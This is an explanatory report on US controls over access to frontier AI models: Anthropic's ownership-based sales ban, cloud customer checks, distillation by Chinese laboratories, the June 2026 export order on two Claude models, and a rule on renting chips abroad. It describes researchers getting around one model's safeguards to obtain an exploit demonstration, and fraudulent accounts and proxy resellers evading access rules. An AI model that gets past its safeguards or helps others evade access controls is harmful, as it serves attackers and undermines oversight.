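Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The rule covers Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

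The word "headquartered" matters because a test based on place of incorporation would miss some of China's biggest technology companies, including Alibaba, which are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run their business from China.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad can't easily refuse, whatever its staff want. It worried that such companies would use Claude to build products for China's military and intelligence services, or to train competing models. The argument about data is weaker, because a subsidiary that uses Claude never holds the model's weights, but a parent company could still order the subsidiary to share its access or the answers it has collected.

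An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that estimate was right, Chinese-controlled companies had been substantial customers. Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that Anthropic also expected some of them to move to its rivals.

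Affected customers can object that the rule ignores what they do. A Singapore company that uses Claude to answer customers' emails loses access on the same terms as a supplier to the Chinese army if a Chinese parent owns most of it, and it can regain access only by changing owners. Anthropic would answer that a parent can quickly change a subsidiary's purpose and that Anthropic would probably not find out. This is a reasonable argument for caution with the strongest models, but it is less persuasive for older and weaker ones because anyone can download close substitutes.

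### Counting ownership through a chain of companies

To apply an ownership test, a seller uses the customer's legal name to look up its shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the seller looks up that company's owners, and continues until it reaches people, governments or widely held companies. Public registers differ in how much they disclose, so the seller may have to buy data or ask the customer for documents.

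Suppose a software firm in Berlin wants to use Claude. Its managers own 40% of it, and a holding company in Singapore owns the other 60%. A company in Shanghai owns 80% of the Singapore holding company, and a Singaporean family owns the rest. There are two ways to count the Shanghai company's stake in the Berlin firm:

- **Multiplying the shares:** The indirect stake is 80% × 60% = 48%, so the Berlin firm may use Claude.
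- **Following control:** The Shanghai company controls the Singapore company, and therefore controls its whole 60% stake. The Berlin firm may not use Claude.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to count indirect ownership, but its emphasis on control fits checking control at each link rather than multiplying the percentages. The US Treasury's sanctions rule also checks each link, though it counts only ownership of 50% or more, not other kinds of control. The choice matters more in longer chains. With three links of 60% each, multiplying gives the parent a stake of about 22% in the last company, although it controls every company in the chain.

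The result can also change after the customer signs up. If the Berlin managers sell 5% of the firm to a company in Beijing, the multiplied Chinese stakes add up to 53%, and the firm is over the limit by either method. Its address and bank card stay the same, so a seller that checked ownership only once would not notice.

Ownership percentages don't always show who controls a company. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned is not over the limit, and a founder with extra voting rights can control a company while owning much less than half. Anthropic's broader wording about control could cover both cases, but someone would have to read the shareholders' agreement to find out.

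### What the cloud companies ask

When a model is sold through a cloud marketplace, the company that wrote the rule is not the one that knows the customer. On Bedrock, Claude is legally "sold by Anthropic", according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and the customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. Those terms date from August 2025, before the ownership rule, but they incorporate Anthropic's policy on supported regions, so Anthropic could extend a new restriction to Bedrock by changing that policy. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported that the ownership rule affects customers on other companies' clouds.

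Anthropic has the right to ask a Bedrock customer to verify its identity and its use of Claude, and to suspend it for breaking the policy. But the customer pays AWS, and the arrangement gives Anthropic no access to the customer's part of the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Anthropic may therefore not know when it has reason to question a customer.

AWS does collect some information at Anthropic's request. Before using Claude for the first time, a Bedrock customer generally has to submit:

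- its name and website
- its industry
- whether the users will be inside or outside the company
- a description of the planned use.

AWS's *Request access to models* lists no field for owners or parent companies on the form customers submit. AWS grants access immediately after the customer submits it, which leaves no time to investigate first. One form from an organisation's main account also covers its other accounts, and AWS doesn't require the form on every Bedrock interface.

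Anthropic itself asks only slightly more. It runs Claude Platform on AWS and asks customers setting it up for their name, type of organisation, country and intended use. The Berlin firm could answer all of these questions truthfully without revealing its owner in Shanghai.

AWS can apply a rule based on countries. In *Bedrock Claude model access request failure*, a thread on AWS's user forum from before the ownership rule, AWS support told a customer who couldn't get Claude that some models were available only in certain regions. In another thread, *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, a customer in Serbia lost access to Claude, and AWS support said the reason was a Russian tax address. The customer said the address had always been Serbian. Checking an address takes little time or money, but it can exclude the wrong people and doesn't show who owns a company.

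It is unclear whether Google or Microsoft checks who owns a customer before letting it use Claude.

Local resellers make ownership checks even harder. In many countries, companies buy cloud services from a reseller that sets up the account, pays the hyperscaler and invoices the customer. The hyperscaler's billing record may then name the reseller, which would pass an ownership check. Only the reseller knows who the real customer is, and it would lose revenue by turning that customer away.

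The hyperscalers have little commercial reason to check more carefully who owns their customers. Careful checks cost money and lose sales, and Anthropic's rule is a company policy, not a law. AWS also does business with some of the companies that Anthropic excludes. For example, it sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, where Alibaba may not buy Claude. Government know-your-customer rules would give cloud companies a stronger reason to check.

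### OpenAI's block in 2024 and Microsoft's exception

OpenAI had introduced a simpler restriction in July 2024, when it began blocking API traffic from China and other places where it did not offer its service. The block depended on where a request came from, so it did not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in a supported country.

OpenAI's restriction on access from China also did not apply to Azure. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China from data centres outside the country, and said that its service had not changed. A developer in Shanghai could therefore lose access to GPT-4 through OpenAI while a bank there kept using it through Microsoft.

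Microsoft had the right to sell OpenAI's models under its own rules about who could buy them, as it did with its sales to the Pentagon. OpenAI's block therefore mostly affected individual developers and small companies without an Azure contract, since larger companies had Azure as an approved alternative.

Anthropic's rule is stronger as written because its terms also apply to customers on Bedrock and Google Cloud. A Chinese-controlled company that uses Claude there is breaking its contract, whereas an eligible Azure customer in China was not. But such a company is hard for Anthropic to find, because the contract doesn't identify the customers.

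### Reported gaps and cut-offs

By July 2026, ten months after the announcement, the Financial Times had found several large Chinese companies still using Claude. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), a summary on Investing.com, describes three kinds of access:

- Ant Financial, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity.
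- ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions.
- Some companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries on cloud platforms, including Microsoft Azure.

These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law, so Anthropic's main response was to close accounts.

An ownership check should have worked best against Ant. If the accounts were in the Singapore entity's real name, finding its parent company would have taken a few minutes. The accounts probably went undetected because nobody looked. The same check would not work against ByteDance's arrangement, because the customer is an individual engineer with no parent company to find. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, ByteDance did not itself provide access to Claude, and its engineers used virtual private networks,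 which hide a user's location.

On Azure, neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has all the information needed to enforce Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies. Microsoft knows who pays for the account. Anthropic runs Claude there, but its safety systems won't flag ordinary office work by a Chinese-owned subsidiary. To enforce the ban, the two companies would have to compare records, or Microsoft would have to check ownership itself.

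Anthropic has responded by monitoring signs of where its users really are, such as the time zone on their computers, and by trying to shut down "transfer stations", services that relay requests from China through accounts abroad. The Information reported that Anthropic has also begun requiring some customers to provide a government photo ID and a picture of themselves.

The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, just after Anthropic announced the ID checks, though he didn't know whether they were the reason. That weekend he switched to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also prohibits customers in China but did not require ID. If one American laboratory has stricter checks, a customer may therefore switch to another, which would do little for the national security aims Anthropic gave for its rule.

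Photo ID is also poor evidence of ownership. It can show that a user has a Chinese passport, but not where the user lives or who owns the user's employer. A Chinese citizen who runs an American-owned company in California is allowed to use Claude, while a German manager at the Berlin firm might not be.

Some of Anthropic's detection methods have damaged trust. Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code after reports that the program contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described the code as an experiment from March to prevent account abuse and copying, and said that stronger safeguards had replaced it. Alibaba had little standing to object as a customer, since the ownership rule should already have excluded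 it. But permitted customers also run Claude Code on their computers, and they too may dislike finding undisclosed checks in it.

Intermediaries themselves have sometimes cut off users. Cursor, a coding tool that offers several laboratories' models, blocked developers in China from using American ones, according to The Information. Those developers had previously been able to use Anthropic's and Google's models through it. An integrator like Cursor can see where its users connect from, but a laboratory may not be able to when all the requests arrive through the integrator's account.

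### The copying allegations

Anthropic's rule was partly meant to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Laboratories often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can distill another company's model by sending it a very large number of prompts and collecting the replies. It can also use the stronger model to invent practice tasks for its own model or to grade that model's attempts.

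In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and answering politically sensitive questions in ways that censors would accept | Request data traced to particular researchers |
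| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Request data, technical infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic could also compare the activity it observed with the model that MiniMax later released.

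Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

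Such campaigns are hard to spot partly because each account's activity can look ordinary. Spread evenly over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Individual prompts can look harmless too. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

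### Proxy resellers and the clouds

The laboratories got much of their access through proxy services, which resell Claude and other frontier models without permission. Anthropic's terms allow a business to build Claude into a product for its own users, but not to resell Claude itself without Anthropic's approval. A proxy service violates the resale ban regardless of who its customers are, and also violates the regional policy if they are in China.

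One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic closed an account, the network could replace it.

These networks spread their requests over Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. On Bedrock, AWS would have to notice the pattern, and it would see only the requests that reached AWS. A campaign divided among three platforms might look unremarkable on each. A laboratory that sells through several clouds therefore loses the single point of control it has when every request goes through its own interface. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud companies, other laboratories and the authorities, which partly makes up for this loss. Some of its evidence against the three laboratories came from industry partners that had seen the same activity on their platforms.

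Anthropic did not break down its figures by channel, so the share of the copying that went through cloud platforms is unknown. Because Anthropic can't see prompts on Bedrock, its totals may leave out some of the traffic there.

### Replies and the strength of the evidence

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic meant to hold back China's development, and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry.

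Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, so Tian's argument doesn't rebut its complaint about fake accounts and broken terms. Tian is more convincing about motive, because Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to restrict them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, told Fortune that investors might doubt Anthropic's future profits if rivals could copy its models cheaply. That gave Anthropic a reason to seek protection, but also a reason not to publicize the problem.

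In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), issued an advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. The agencies also identify cloud providers and third-party resellers as routes the companies used.

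The evidence that copying happened is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies call distillation the core of the laboratories' strategy. Counts of exchanges can't establish either claim. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, so Claude probably contributed much less to its models than to MiniMax's, although DeepSeek may have taken more from other laboratories.

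### What laboratories and the government did next

Anthropic built classifiers to recognise copying and tools to find accounts that act together. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudulent users had exploited most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for ordinary customers. If this works, it could be the most valuable defence on a cloud platform, because it would be built into the model and wouldn't require Anthropic to know who the customer is.

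The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings. A White House memo in April called the copying "unacceptable", and the September advisory recommended countermeasures to companies. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, asked Congress to go further and penalise China through export controls on advanced computing power. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting them would also limit the copying.

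Existing export controls don't directly cover what Anthropic complained about. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". A Chinese company that sends Claude millions of questions receives only answers, while the weights stay in an American company's data centre. Wolf thought the Alibaba allegations had made the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to technology that foreign customers use through a cloud, more likely to pass.

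## Export controls on hosted models and rented chips

Wolf's view that querying a model is not exporting it matched the US Commerce Department's position for more than a decade. In June 2026 the department abandoned that position for one company, Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. In November the department issued a general rule on another kind of remote access, in which data centres abroad rent advanced chips to Chinese companies.

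### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through AWS, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the finding within days. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to a call from a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary.

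On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

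The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

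Both grounds work only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of software in a cloud was not an export if no code or controlled technology was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), but it did not cover access to a running model, and the Trump administration never enforced it. Congress would also have little need for the Remote Access Security Act if existing law already covered remote access.

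The letter's worldwide scope is even harder to justify. Section 744.22 covers particular countries, yet a Canadian lawyer and a French engineer on Anthropic's staff would have needed a licence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the letter 18 days after sending it, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide whether the letter was lawful.

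### Withdrawal from every platform

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A cloud company could not have done much better. AWS knows which company holds an account, but it has no record of the people who use that company's application, who at an American hospital might include a Canadian nurse and a Filipino doctor.

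AI Radar AWS (2026), an automated digest of AWS announcements, reports that both models disappeared from Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, while Claude Opus 4.8 and every other Bedrock model stayed available. The State of AI reports that Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, also lost Fable 5, and that some sessions failed during use. Anthropic later had to restore access on Google Cloud as well.

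Anthropic could switch off the models it operated itself, but AWS had to switch them off on Bedrock. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but a cloud company that knowingly kept serving the models would have risked taking part in an export violation. Several companies therefore removed the models from their catalogues, even though the government had sent nothing comparable to their customers.

### The terms of restoration

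Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then restored the model to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days, even though it has stronger safeguards. The delay makes some sense, because the government could vet a short list of Mythos users but not the general public.

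On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the original controls, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic's direct customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, and cloud customers followed soon after. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to:

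- give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier laboratories.

Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, and it is unclear which ones the government had demanded. The classifier affected every customer because it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. The government had thus changed the runtime safeguards on a commercial model without regulating any cloud company.

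Anthropic disputes that the bypass justified the order. It gave the same task to less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The result doesn't settle whether the government was right to worry, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

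The administration blamed Anthropic, with a senior official saying its "recklessness" in responding to the reported weakness had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a critical commentary, argued that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain when similar abilities are available elsewhere. But Commerce also got a stricter classifier and earlier access to future models, so it may have lifted the order because the order had worked.

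### Approval without a licensing law

An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release.

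The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing. Its author, Adam Conner, works on technology policy at the think tank, which is critical of the administration. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with public disclosure and court review.

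The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped laboratories from sharing models with other governments. That uncertainty also affects resellers. AWS can't promise a customer that the government will keep allowing a particular model on its service, though it can promise that the service itself will stay online.

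### The November rule on rented chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to chips, which Commerce can regulate much more easily because someone has to ship them. The department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. Commerce had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through a cloud fell outside the export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exception.

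*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, in some cases. The requirement applies when the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chips are for use in a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau decides applications case by case.

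"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s.

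A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this part if the required reports are made. The table applies both parts to invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A chipmaker sells H200s to a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes, whoever the data centre's customers are |
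| A chipmaker sells H200s to an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore, for European customers | No, if the required reports are made |
| A Japanese operator that already owns its chips starts renting 1,000 H200s to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Yes, and the operator has to apply |
| The same operator rents the subsidiary 500 H200s and has no other Chinese customers | No |
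| The subsidiary uses 1,000 H200s only to recommend products on a shopping site | No, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| The operator was already renting out the 1,000 chips for other work before the rule came out | Yes, by 17 February 2027, or it may face export restrictions |

The second case would change if the American company planned to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The company is exempt from the requirement for the five countries, but not from the restriction on Chinese companies' remote access.

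### What the operator must know

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. Under the rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories are expected to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed places.

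Cloud companies therefore have a legal reason to check ownership, which Anthropic's rule did not give them. The November rule also covers indirect access. If a local reseller rents 1,000 chips and passes them on to a company in Shenzhen, the operator can't treat the reseller as the user when it has good reason to suspect who the real user is.

An operator also can't lower the chip count by dividing a large customer's work among its own connected buildings, because the rule adds up chips across "linked data centres", which are networked to share resources and balance work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

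The rule targets overseas data centres and requires a licence only when someone moves chips abroad or changes their use there. A data centre in Virginia that rents American-bought chips to a Chinese company therefore seems not to need a licence under it, although US authorities could investigate such a customer more easily.

The rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time to measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. The first effects are on customer records and contracts. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have to seek a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. There may also be disputes over earlier remote-access arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about their legal status "contestable", which matters to operators that relied on the department's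 old advice.

### Earlier proposals to identify cloud customers

The idea of making cloud companies investigate customers predates the November rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposed adapting banks' checks against money laundering. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers that used enough computing power to develop a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. A cloud company can cut off one customer and keep serving the rest, whereas export controls on chips apply to a whole shipment. Heim and other researchers later developed the idea into four roles for companies that supply computing power.

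Commerce proposed a rule of its own in January 2024. It had two main parts:

- American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them.
- They would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce had not finalised the rule by then and appears not to have done so since.

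The 2024 draft dealt with American cloud companies and all their foreign customers. The November 2026 rule covers American chips in data centres abroad, whoever owns them, but only when the customer is from one of the listed places. A cloud company in the United States still has no general duty under either measure to find out who owns a foreign customer that rents its chips.

### Measuring a customer's computing power

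Many proposals use the amount of computation to decide which customers to check. A simple formula estimates it:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work really achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large training run may reach only about 40%. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses them for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

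1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

Suppose a law requires cloud companies to report any customer that runs more than 2 × 10^24 operations in a month. A customer renting 3,000 chips from one company would exceed that limit, but could avoid being reported by renting 1,000 from each of three companies.

| Provider | Chips | Operations in 30 days | Above 2 × 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
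| First | 1,000 | 1.04 × 10^24 | No |
| Second | 1,000 | 1.04 × 10^24 | No |
| Third | 1,000 | 1.04 × 10^24 | No |
| All three together | 3,000 | 3.11 × 10^24 | Yes |

No provider has broken the law, and none can see the customer's total across all three. A regulator could calculate that total by collecting reports at a lower threshold and adding them up for each ultimate owner. This would work only if all three providers had identified the same owner, which is difficult when the customer signs up through three subsidiaries.

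A customer would find it hard to split a single training run across three clouds, because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training and connections between different companies' data centres are far slower than those inside one building. It could much more easily split work into independent jobs, such as running many copies of a finished model or generating training data for a new one.

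The result also depends on what the law requires providers to count. If each provider assumed the chips ran at full speed, 1,000 chips would account for 2.59 × 10^24 operations, and all three providers would have to report the customer. This assumption would close the gap, but it would also catch companies that rent chips for busy periods and leave them idle overnight.

The November rule avoids the problem of utilisation by counting capacity. Each chip in the example has a TPP of 16,000 if its speed is for 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 chips total 16 million, and renting them to a Chinese customer would put each of the three data centres over the limit. If the chips were split among five unconnected data centres, each would supply 600 chips, or 9.6 million TPP, and stay below the limit. The rule also ignores time, so a customer could use 740 chips at one data centre for a year at 40% utilisation,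 performing about 9.3 × 10^24 operations, without crossing the limit.

### Volume and purpose

Even a perfect count of operations would not show what a customer is doing, which might be building a competitor to Claude or running an airline's helpline. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token. The 1.04 × 10^24 operations in the example are therefore enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.5 trillion tokens, or for a finished model of the same size to write over seven billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

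Knowing that a customer is training a model does not reveal the model's purpose either. A model trained to predict protein structures could serve a drug company or a weapons programme, and the chips would run in much the same way. The November rule exempts recommender systems, so an operator has to decide whether a Chinese customer is using a thousand chips to rank videos or to train a chatbot, and the customer has a reason to say it is ranking videos.

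Some dangerous work also takes very little computing power, so the amount a customer uses is a better guide to whether they could build a frontier model than to whether they are misusing one. Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, which could be enough to weaken its refusals, takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. That is roughly four millionths of the total in the example, and no sensible threshold would catch it.

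### Privacy

People object to identity checks because the checks make a cloud company collect passports, ownership records and descriptions of confidential projects, which it could leak or have to hand over to a government. To check a customer's purpose, the company may also have to look at the customer's code or data. Journalists, dissidents and start-ups with a secret product have legitimate reasons to avoid this scrutiny.

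A high threshold answers part of the objection. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 750 chips cost more than $1 million a month, and few private individuals spend that much. Checking who owns the companies that do requires corporate records, not access to their prompts. Banks already ask large business customers for similar information. This answer works for the November rule's ownership test, but less well for its exemption, which depends on how the customer uses the chips.

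It doesn't work at all for the approach Commerce took in June. To let Americans keep using Fable 5 while excluding foreigners, Anthropic and the cloud companies would have had to establish the nationality of the person behind each request, including staff at hospitals and law firms. A rule based on nationality requires much more personal information than one based on the ownership of large customers.

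### Foreign clouds

If only American cloud companies had to investigate customers, a customer that disliked the questions could move to a foreign competitor. The 2024 draft had this weakness because it applied to American companies and their resellers. If the rules were strict, American companies could lose business and the government could learn less about the customers it most wanted to monitor.

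The November rule avoids much of this problem by tying its controls to the chips. An operator in Japan or Brazil with no American owner still needs a licence to use covered chips for large Chinese customers, even if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and it can add foreign companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

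These powers depend on foreign data centres continuing to need American technology. A cloud built with Chinese chips is outside the rule, and each new restriction gives customers another reason to pay for one. The United States also can't easily inspect foreign data centres, so it relies on operators to report honestly and on suppliers to notice when they don't. The rule should work best while American chips are much better than the alternatives and come from a few companies that know their buyers.

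### Downloadable models

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over who uses them. A user can copy the model onto private computers and remove its refusals, without needing an account that a reseller could suspend.

In the June episode, Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 everywhere, but it could not force the withdrawal of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the disputed demonstration. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework for frontier models also leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". It relies on developers to cooperate with Washington, which Chinese laboratories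 have little reason to do.

Supporters of control through the cloud can reply that downloaded models still need chips. A company that wants to serve an open model to millions of people, or train its successor, needs thousands of chips and will often rent them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right choke points, and the November rule targets one of them. The rule could restrict a Chinese laboratory's ability to train the next open model, though it can't affect models already published.

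This reply is much weaker for small users. A criminal group or a military unit can run a capable open model on a single server in its own building, with a handful of chips, far below any threshold. Controls on hosted models therefore matter mainly for abilities that no downloadable model has yet. Finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report did not require such abilities, if Anthropic's comparison is right, but the full abilities of Mythos 5 probably had no downloadable equivalent.
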